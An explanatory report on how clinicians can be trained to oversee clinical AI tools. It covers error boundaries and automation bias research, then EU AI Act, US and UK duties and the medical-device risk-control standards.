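# Training clinicians to oversee clinical AI systems

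## What users must understand about clinical AI, and why oversight depends on it

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out a task in patient care. Machine learning programs derive their rules from data, such as thousands of old scans, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Hospitals and general practices use these systems to read images, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and draft notes. In most such uses, a clinician stays responsible for the decision and has to catch the system's mistakes. This duty is commonly called human oversight, which means that a person checks a system's output or operation and has the ability and authority to override or stop it.

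How well people can oversee clinical AI is a question for human factors, also called ergonomics. This discipline studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and applies the findings to design. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the United Kingdom's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), lists training among eight principles for AI in healthcare. According to the paper, staff need a baseline understanding of how the AI works and chances to practise and keep their skills. It is not obvious what that baseline should include, because a person can learn a good deal about how a system works and still fail to catch its mistakes.

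### Four kinds of clinical AI system

An image reader analyses scans or photographs. One example is Transpara, which radiologists used in a large Swedish breast-screening trial. According to Lund University, whose researchers ran the trial, the software gave each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings on the image.

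A risk score uses data from a patient's record to estimate how likely it is that something is happening or will happen. The Epic Sepsis Model produces alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

A language-model assistant answers questions in free text. The example with the best-known clinical results is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that doctors have used in trials to work through difficult cases. Its output can be a full diagnosis with reasons, and it varies with how the doctor words the question.

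An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the note. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) count scribes among the generative systems now spreading through patient care. In a general practice, a scribe might turn ten minutes of talk about a cough into a history, a list of findings and a plan, which the doctor corrects and signs. The draft may include a finding that nobody mentioned, or omit one that the patient did mention, in which case nothing on the page shows the doctor that it is missing.

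Some of these systems take more work to check than others. A radiologist can look at the region that an image-reading system has marked, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis unaided. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. He calls this a hypothesis, and no trial in his review tested it.

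### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three figures determine how often a system that flags a condition is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients in question who have the condition, so it depends on the clinic's patients rather than the software.

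A hypothetical AI tool flags pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, on CT scans with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A hospital runs it on 1,000 scans, of which 200 show a clot, so the prevalence is 20%.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Tool does not flag it | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 180 clots, misses 20 and raises 40 false flags. It gives 940 right answers and 60 wrong ones.

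If the radiologist overseeing the tool agrees with every answer, she also gets 940 right, and her oversight adds nothing. If she overturns 60 answers at random, about 56 of them will have been right and about 4 wrong, so the total falls to about 888. Her disagreements raise the total only if more than half of the answers she overturns are wrong. This calculation treats a missed clot and a false flag as equally bad, which no clinician would. To raise the total, she needs more than general trust or scepticism. She has to know something about which 60 answers are wrong, either from the scan itself or from what she knows about the tool.

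Prevalence matters because it affects how many of a model's flags are right. In the example, 180 of 220 flags are right, or 82%. The sepsis model did far worse. Sánchez cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which only 12% of its alerts were right, with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Those figures imply that roughly 7% of the stays involved sepsis. Because so few did, false alerts far outnumbered true ones. A nurse who knew only the specificity could easily assume that most alerts were right. Experience on the ward would not have corrected her quickly, because, as Sánchez observes, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from that how a model performs across a population.

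### Mental models and the error boundary

In psychology, a user's mental model of a system is the set of beliefs about its abilities, limits and behaviour that she uses to predict what it will do. These beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, a good mental model helps a person interpret the system's output, predict and mentally simulate its operation, and understand its limits. Instructions, explanations and experience all shape a mental model, so a clinician without any training will still form one from the sales presentation, a colleague's remarks and the first few cases.

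For oversight, the most useful part of a mental model is the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) reduce it to the question "When does the AI err?" and argue that a person who can answer it knows when to accept a recommendation and when to override it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned, after a year with a system, that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. She can apply this rule to her next patient even though it includes nothing about algorithms.

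Some boundaries are harder to learn. In their experiments, Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the boundary, which they call parsimony and stochasticity, and the number of features that describe each case. A parsimonious boundary takes few words to describe ("unreliable under the age of 65"). With a stochastic boundary, the system fails on some patients under 65 and not on others, with nothing visible to tell them apart. All three factors affected people's mental models and how well person and machine performed together. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ a great deal in how well people can oversee them.

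Language models probably make matters worse, though this is so far more a topic for research than a finding. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, gives three reasons: they are opaque, they adapt, and they increasingly act on the user's behalf across files and applications.

### Knowing how a system works and knowing what it will do

Researchers distinguish between structural and functional mental models. A structural model covers how the system works inside, including what data it takes in, what it computes, and how it arrives at an output. A functional model covers what the system does and how to use it. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a set of university course notes, gives the textbook view that functional models are useful for everyday use and structural models for dealing with breakdowns, and that people rarely develop a structural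 model just by using a system.

Oversight is largely about breakdowns, but the evidence is mixed on whether clinicians need lessons in machine learning to handle them. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls, but the paper's own experiment had the opposite result.

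Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter with an AI assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered suggestions. The researchers had rigged the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake, and they expected the group with the fuller explanation to catch more of them. That group did better on a quiz about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use, but they accepted more faulty suggestions per word written and their finished letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made people trust its output too much.

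This result calls for caution. The participants were not clinicians, and the task involved grammar rather than clinical findings such as clots. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group with the shorter video and 42% of the other, although a check found no effect of native language. In a pilot with eight people, the difference had been in the expected direction. The experiment does show that a structural explanation can succeed as teaching, as measured by a quiz, without improving oversight.

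A likely reason is that neither video's list of topics included the kinds of mistake the assistant made. The longer one explained how the assistant worked but left people to find out for themselves when it would be wrong. Some facts about how a tool is built do help users predict its errors, though others, such as the number of layers in its neural network, do not. For example, if the embolism tool receives only the CT images and none of the patient's history, a radiologist can work out that it will not account for a clot already known from last year.

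### The cost of following wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement from five radiology societies, warns that this bias can weaken an image reader's ability to oversee the system.

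The clearest measurement comes from a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

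| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of these images right. When the suggested grade was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow it.

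The size of the effect does not carry over to a real clinic. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study also compares images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, not to unaided reading, so it does not show how far bad advice lowered the radiologists' performance below their unaided level. Experts also may not always be vulnerable. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that how far expertise protects a reader may depend on the task.

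Clinicians find it harder to notice that they have missed something the system did not flag, because there is no wrong suggestion to question. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI.

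Something similar happens with text. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues had 18 US clinicians label the medical terms in clinical notes for about eight hours each. When software had already filled in some labels, the clinicians still corrected wrong ones but added fewer of their own, and they said in exit surveys that they had been thorough. The task was not note-writing, but anyone who signs a scribe's draft also has to add what is missing.

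### The cost of rejecting right advice

Training that makes clinicians suspicious of AI could lead them to reject help that improves their work, such as the AI support tested in the Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and 80.5% with AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support detected a larger share of cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Sánchez reports that the same trial detected 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI.

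Gommers and colleagues compared two ways of organising screening. They did not count how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark, and part of the gain may have come from sorting mammograms by risk. Still, the marks could help only if radiologists acted on them. A radiologist who had learned to ignore them would have missed some of those additional cancers, harming the women who had them.

In other settings, the larger problem may be that clinicians ignore good advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite controlled studies of AI systems that offer a second opinion, in which disuse was more common and more consequential than over-reliance. The GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews may be another example. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases to solve with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it,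 a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. To explain the small difference between the two groups, Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors prompted the model poorly, held to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test any of these explanations.

### The ironies of automation

A clinician assigned to supervise an AI system may not be able to do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar problem in process plants, where computers were taking over the controls and operators were left to monitor them and step in when they failed. Bainbridge argued that automation removes what this job requires. Skills fade without use. Operators come to know the process only by acting on it and getting feedback, and those taught in a classroom without practical exercises will understand little and remember less. Even a highly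 motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear by what standard the operator should judge them.

A radiologist is better placed than Bainbridge's operator because she still practises by reading scans, but part of the argument applies to her too. Among the 780 scans that the embolism tool leaves unflagged, 20 contain a clot, or one in 39. If the supplier raises the sensitivity to 98% at the same specificity, the tool misses 4 clots instead of 20, and only one in 191 unflagged scans contains a clot. This is safer for patients, but it gives the radiologist far fewer chances to learn what a miss looks like, and when she overlooks one she may never hear of it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which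 rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the people who monitor them.

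## Who must train users, and what laws and standards ask for

Bainbridge thought that reliable systems need the greatest investment in training. The supplier knows how it built and tested the system, while the care organisation (the hospital or practice that uses it) knows its own patients, staff and routines. Clinicians have a professional duty to work within their competence, but they can hardly discover a product's weaknesses by themselves. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for training in the most detail, between the supplier (which the Act calls the "provider") and the care organisation (the "deployer"). The United States and the United Kingdom rely on device rules, safety standards and a lot of advice.

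The Act places very few duties on clinicians as individuals. It defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. A general practitioner who owns her practice is therefore a deployer and has a deployer's duties. If a radiologist is employed by a hospital, the hospital is the deployer and meets its duties partly through her work.

General AI literacy training is about AI as a class of technology, while product-specific training is about one system as a particular organisation has set it up. The Act deals with the two kinds of training in separate articles, which cover different systems and apply from different dates.

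### General AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 of the AI Act covers every AI system that staff use at work, including scribes and chat assistants that are not subject to the Act's stricter rules. It has applied since February 2025, but legislators weakened it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording. Suppliers and care organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Both versions require them to consider what staff already know, where they will use the system, and on whom.

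The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and made compliance more burdensome, particularly for smaller enterprises. That argument is reasonable for a four-person practice that uses one AI scribe but weaker for a university hospital with dozens of systems, and the new wording does not distinguish between them.

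The amendment changed less than it may seem, because the old duty already required only effort. The amendment removed the word "sufficient", which had given inspectors a standard for judging that effort. They could have asked whether a hospital's course was adequate for people who read AI-marked mammograms. A hospital that now gives everyone the same yearly online module can reasonably claim to have supported AI literacy, whatever the staff learned from it. But the instruction to consider their knowledge and setting still counts against a uniform course. Guidance may make the duty stricter in practice. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

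Neither version was well suited to oversight. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A nurse could meet this definition and still not know how few of her ward's sepsis alerts are right. She needs product-specific training to learn that, and such training depends on other articles of the Act.

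### The systems that carry stricter duties

Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A medical device counts as high-risk if it is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, and needs an independent body to assess it before sale. The law firm briefing *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) says this would include most AI medical devices. It would almost certainly include the embolism tool.

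Many tools that clinicians use every day would not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Manufacturers of most medical devices in the lowest risk class declare conformity without an independent assessment, and an AI scribe that only transcribes and tidies a conversation may not be a medical device at all. A care organisation that uses such a product has only the Act's Article 4 duty on AI literacy. This is odd for training, since a scribe's omissions are among the harder errors to notice.

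Under Article 25, anyone, including a care organisation, who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a hospital might buy a general-purpose language model for drafting letters and then configure it to suggest diagnoses. If the new use makes the system high-risk, the hospital has to write the instructions for use that it would otherwise have received from the supplier. A department that adapts a chatbot informally might not realise that it has taken on these obligations.

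### What the supplier must tell the care organisation

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text with the 2026 amendments included, requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable uses that could endanger health and, "when appropriate", report performance for specific patient groups and specify the input data. Other required items include the oversight measures, changes to the system that the supplier planned in advance, maintenance and software updates, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

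Much of this information can be used to teach the error boundary. If a tool performs worse on scans with motion artefact, or in patients who have had lung surgery, Article 13 gives the care organisation a legal basis for expecting to be told. Before the Act applies, the organisation can ask for the same information in a purchase contract.

Even with accurate instructions, the care organisation still has to work out how often the tool's flags are right among its own patients. At a hospital where 20% of scans show a clot, 82% of the embolism tool's flags are right. If another hospital scans patients more liberally and finds a clot in only 5% of scans, then 1,000 scans include 50 clots, of which the tool flags 45. It also flags about 48 of the 950 scans without a clot, so only about 49% of its flags are right. Both hospitals could receive the same instructions, but the second would mislead its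 radiologists if it used the first hospital's training slides.

Article 13 also addresses the deployer, and a clinician may never see the document because a hospital's procurement or IT department may file it when the software arrives. The article requires the supplier to provide information but not to teach anyone. Under Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, suppliers are to provide training "where appropriate". A care organisation that wants the supplier to run training sessions, or to supply cases on which the tool failed, is safer putting this in the contract.

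### What an overseer must be able to understand and do

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to a syllabus. Paragraph 4 requires the supplier to provide the system so that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table apply these five things to the embolism tool.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be enabled to do | Example for the embolism tool |
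|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that it misses one clot in ten, and notices when flags double after a change of scanner |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that an unflagged scan tempts her to search less carefully |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows what share of flags are right at her own hospital |
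| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Reports a clot on a scan that the tool did not flag |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Knows how to switch the tool off and how scans will then reach a reader |

Point (a) in effect requires users to have an accurate mental model of the system, beyond knowing its name and purpose. But the duty falls on the supplier, who must provide a system that makes this understanding possible. A supplier could meet it with a well-designed display and good instructions, even if no radiologist at a given hospital had read the instructions.

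Point (b) is the least demanding of the five, considering how much harm automation bias can do. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but does not require the supplier to show that they resist it. A single slide could make people aware that the bias exists, but they might still fail to notice it in their own work, as the clinicians in the study by Levy and colleagues did.

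Paragraph 4 of Article 14 also mentions over-reliance and the power to override, but not under-reliance. The requirement to interpret output correctly could be read to cover under-reliance, but a hospital that based a course only on the article's wording might still leave its radiologists too suspicious of the software.

Under paragraph 3 of Article 14, the supplier can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the care organisation to carry out, or do both. Training is usually one of the care organisation's measures, so Article 14 depends on what the Act requires of hospitals.

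### What the care organisation must do

The central rule is Article 26(2), which requires care organisations to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

These words require more than Article 4 does. They list competence and training separately, so on a natural reading a certificate of attendance does not establish competence, and a skilled radiologist with no training on the tool does not qualify. No course can provide authority, and a junior doctor who must ring a consultant before going against the software's advice lacks it, however well she understands the system. Support presumably includes time. If a hospital introduces image-reading software and then raises each radiologist's quota because it assumes the software saves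 time, it may be taking away the time she needs to check the software's output.

The Act does not specify how much competence is necessary, or set training hours, a curriculum or a test. Article 26(3) also leaves care organisations free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures. This freedom is sensible because clinicians need different training for a sepsis alert than for an image reader, but it means each hospital has to define its own standard and be ready to defend it.

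Other parts of the article bear on training less directly:

- The care organisation must take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions, which is difficult if they do not know what the instructions contain.
- It must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. Frontline staff therefore need to know what to report and to whom.
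- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Matched to final reports, such logs could show how often clinicians accept or override the advice.
- An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it puts a high-risk system into service. Notice of this kind is no substitute for onboarding, which is product-specific training before a person first uses the system on patients.

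### When the duties apply, and whether medical devices will keep them

Article 4 applies now. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the amending regulation moved the start of Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act set. For the uses listed separately in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients, these articles apply from 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, the delays were due to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

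A supplier that has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the 2028 deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital that buys an established product in 2029 might therefore receive no Article 13 instructions with it. The Act treats systems intended for public authorities separately, so a public hospital should check which rules apply to it.

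Medical devices are still subject to these articles, though legislators could change that by then. The Act's Annex I lists the product laws it relates to in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, which includes the EU's medical device regulations. Almost none of the Act applies to products under Section B, and their own legislation has to supply equivalent rules. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a briefing from a Portuguese innovation institute, describes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 to move Section A laws into Section B. The final regulation moved only machinery. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that devices stay in Section A and that the Act's requirements still apply to them directly.

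A second attempt is under way in a separate reform of the device regulations, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Simmons & Simmons warned that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It is not yet law, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

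The training requirement most at risk is the duty on hospitals. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they told the Commission to write the substance of Articles 13 and 14 into machinery law, but they did not list Article 26. If devices followed the same route, suppliers would probably still have to explain their products, but the requirement that hospitals assign competent and trained overseers could lapse. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a campaign paper against the earlier amendments, cites a warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that removing deployers' obligations and AI literacy could leave health professionals without the support they need to use AI safely.

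Some requirements could be limited even if devices stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that suppliers need not meet the same requirement twice. These exemptions can limit Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers is the most secure of the product-specific rules while devices remain in Section A. A care organisation planning for 2028 can reasonably build its programme around Article 26(2), since the training would be worth having even if the law changed.

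### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the companies that make and sell medical devices, and it does not generally regulate how doctors practise. Its regulation for software that triages medical images requires the labelling to describe the intended user, the user training, and situations in which the device may fail or perform below its expected level. The regulation would cover the embolism tool if the tool moved suspicious scans up the reading list. A supplier must therefore say what training users need, but the regulation does not require a hospital to provide it.

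Most of what the FDA has written on the subject is advice. Its 2016 guidance on human factors explains how manufacturers should study use errors and test a device with representative users, who should get training similar to what real users will receive. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published transparency principles for machine-learning devices, which call for suppliers to tell users about a device's performance and limitations, including known biases and failure modes. A draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software recommends what suppliers put in labelling and suggests a model card, a short standard summary of how a model performs and for whom. These documents influence what companies submit to the FDA, but companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

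A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from device law. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians can check the software's reasoning, but the law does not require anyone to train them to do so.

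The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that organisations give staff general AI literacy training and role-specific training on the tools they use, including the tools' limitations. It is voluntary. If the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, surveyors would ask to see the training, so the guidance would matter much more.

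### The United Kingdom

In England, two clinical safety standards divide responsibility much as the EU Act does. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. NHS England treats both as mandatory. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Neither standard contains a syllabus for AI, but both affect training through the hazard log. If a hospital records "radiologist overlooks a clot that the tool did not flag" as a hazard and lists training as a control, the training becomes part of its safety case, and the hospital has to check that it is in place and works. This ties each piece of training to a specific error, which Article 4 of the EU Act does not do, but it depends on someone having thought of the hazard.

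In 2022 the NHS reported that no standard governed product-specific training for AI, so hospitals had no agreed way to judge a supplier's training, whether it was a half-day course or a short video. The most specific change since then is NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribing products. It tells organisations to apply the two safety standards and to train users, and says clinicians should review a scribe's output before acting on it. The guidance only partly fills the gap, because it is advice on one type of product and does not specify how many omissions a trained doctor should be able to find in a draft.

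British clinicians also answer to their professional regulators. The General Medical Council requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, whether or not they use AI. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note containing an invented finding can expect to be asked why she signed it. It would be unfair to hold only her responsible if her employer had given her the scribe without warning her that it invents findings.

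### Attendance records and measurable results

A duty to take measures is easy to satisfy on paper. A hospital can enrol its staff in an online module and show an inspector that 96% completed it. The completion rate doesn't show whether staff can recognise a wrong output. Adding a quiz may not help much, given what Rismani and colleagues found with their writing assistant.

Defenders of the weaker duty can reply that a duty of result would be impossible to enforce fairly. AI literacy has no agreed unit of measurement, and one clinician's oversight is hard to measure precisely. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 wrong outputs in a test, she scores 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A regulator that fined hospitals or barred individuals based on such scores would often be punishing bad luck. Managers would also have a reason to choose easy test cases.

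The reply is convincing for general AI literacy and for judging individuals, but much less so for a department using one product. A hospital could run a smaller version of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with its own tool and radiologists. The department's pooled results would be far more precise than any one person's score. Article 26(2) already requires more than effort, because overseers must have the necessary competence, but it does not specify how to establish that they have it.

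A workable duty would require care organisations to measure how well a group of trained users performs when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, and to act on the results, without setting a pass mark in law. No EU, US or UK rule described here states the duty this way, although the English safety standards come close when a hospital lists training as a control. The right-hand column of the table follows this approach by listing evidence that would persuade a sceptical reviewer, which in most rows is more than the rule requires.

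| Duty | Who holds it | Force | Evidence that would show it was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (EU, Article 4) | Supplier and care organisation | Binding now | Training plan by role, with results from before and after; attendance shows only that people came |
| Provide instructions on accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks (EU, Article 13) | Supplier | Binding from August 2028 for devices | Instructions that name the patients and inputs on which performance falls, in terms clinicians can use |
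| Enable overseers to understand, interpret, override and stop the system (EU, Article 14) | Supplier | Binding from August 2028 for devices | Tests in which typical clinicians do each of these things |
| Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support (EU, Article 26(2)) | Care organisation | Binding from August 2028 for devices | Named overseers, results on cases with right and wrong advice, a written right to override, protected time |
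| Monitor the system and report risks (EU, Article 26(5)) | Care organisation | Binding from August 2028 for devices | Regular log reviews, and staff reports that led to action |
| Describe user training and likely failures in the labelling (US, image triage software) | Supplier | Binding | Labelling that matches the training the supplier actually offers |
| Give role-specific training on AI tools (US, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI) | Care organisation | Advisory | Separate content for each role and tool, with results on realistic cases |
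| Control clinical hazards, including through training (England, DCB0129 and DCB0160) | Supplier and care organisation | Mandatory in the NHS | Hazard log that links each training item to an error, with a check that the training reduced it |
| Review a scribe's draft before acting on it (England, NHS guidance) | Clinician | Advisory, alongside binding professional duties | Sampled notes compared with the consultation, counting missed omissions and inventions |

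## Deciding what to leave to training and what to build into the system

A hospital whose hazard log includes "radiologist overlooks a clot that the tool did not flag" can train its radiologists, ask the supplier to change the software, or change when radiologists see the result. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks training last among such responses. The standard is written for manufacturers, but a hospital can apply the same order to its own decisions.

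### The order of risk controls

*Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, describes three options for controlling risk. The manufacturer first tries to eliminate the risk through an inherently safe design, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. One example is electrical equipment whose live parts nobody can touch. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as barriers and alarms, which make harm less likely or less severe. If the risk is still too high, the manufacturer provides information for safety, such as warnings and instructions. Training belongs in this last group because it is a way of delivering that information.

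Suppose the embolism tool often misses clots on scans blurred by the patient's breathing. The supplier could make the software detect blurred scans and display "not analysed", so that nobody mistakes a failed analysis for a clear scan. It could hide the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. Or it could describe the weakness in the instructions and leave the hospital to teach clinicians about it.

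Training comes last because it helps only if the radiologist attended, remembers the lesson months later and thinks of it while reading the scan. A software change applies to every scan, including one that a temporary doctor reads at four in the morning. Medical Device Developments, a trade magazine, quotes the UK regulator's view that users should not have to "read, understand and remember complex instructions". Training also cannot prevent some failures, such as the fading attention that Bainbridge described.

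Clinicians still need training on AI under this order. An engineer can cover a live wire because she knows where it is. The supplier of the embolism tool cannot remove wrong answers in the same way, because it does not know in advance which answers will be wrong. Some risk is always left for the person reading the scan. Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, says manufacturers may still count information as a way to reduce risk.

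According to BSI, the manufacturer must also verify that each control works and check that it creates no new risks. For example, the supplier of the embolism tool might lower the alert threshold, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% but cutting specificity from 95% to 88%. At the hospital where 20% of scans show a clot, the tool would then miss 10 clots in 1,000 scans instead of 20. False flags would rise from 40 to 96, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 82% to 66%. Radiologists who find that one flag in three is false may start to dismiss the true ones too. The manufacturer must verify training in the same way.

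### How the usability standard treats training

IEC 62366-1 (2020), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out a process for usability engineering, which means designing a device so that people can use it safely. The manufacturer describes the intended use, identifies errors that users might make, and writes scenarios in which those errors could cause harm. It then designs the user interface, improves it through early tests, and runs a final test on selected scenarios.

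Training is part of this design work. The companion guidance from IEC covers training and the accompanying documents under user interface specification. A manufacturer that follows this approach plans the training and the screens together, before the software is finished, and can test both.

The standard's process is meant to reduce the risk from use errors but not from abnormal use. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no reasonable change to the interface could control, such as sabotage or deliberate disregard of safety information. A radiologist who searches an unflagged scan less carefully than usual has not deliberately disregarded anything. On a natural reading, the supplier cannot dismiss her lapse as abnormal use just because the manual told her to check every scan.

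Suppliers may resist that reading by arguing that an overlooked clot is a clinical mistake, not a use error. The usability consultancy Userfocus notes that the original standard did not apply to clinical decision-making related to the use of a device, although the current scope contains no such exclusion. Clinical mistakes and use errors are hard to separate when the software's purpose is to inform a diagnosis.

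### Finding where oversight can fail

A task analysis breaks a job into steps and identifies what the person must perceive and know at each step and how the step can fail. According to Johner Institute, it is one of the methods the FDA names for finding critical tasks. The consultancy RegDesk says the FDA defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. Harm includes compromised medical care, so most clinical oversight tasks qualify.

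Oversight of a clinical AI system has five steps. The clinician notices the output, judges how much to trust it, checks it against the patient's data, overrides it if it is wrong, and reports the fault.

Whoever does the analysis should watch clinicians at work, because instructions describe the job as the supplier imagined it. CIEHF gives an example from Thailand, where clinics adopted a Google Health system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. The system had been about as accurate as specialists in an earlier test on existing images, but the clinics had problems with lighting and internet connections that a course on the AI would not have fixed. The lighting affected the quality of the photographs, and the system rejected many that human readers could interpret. Staff retook photographs several times, and queues grew whenever the connection slowed.

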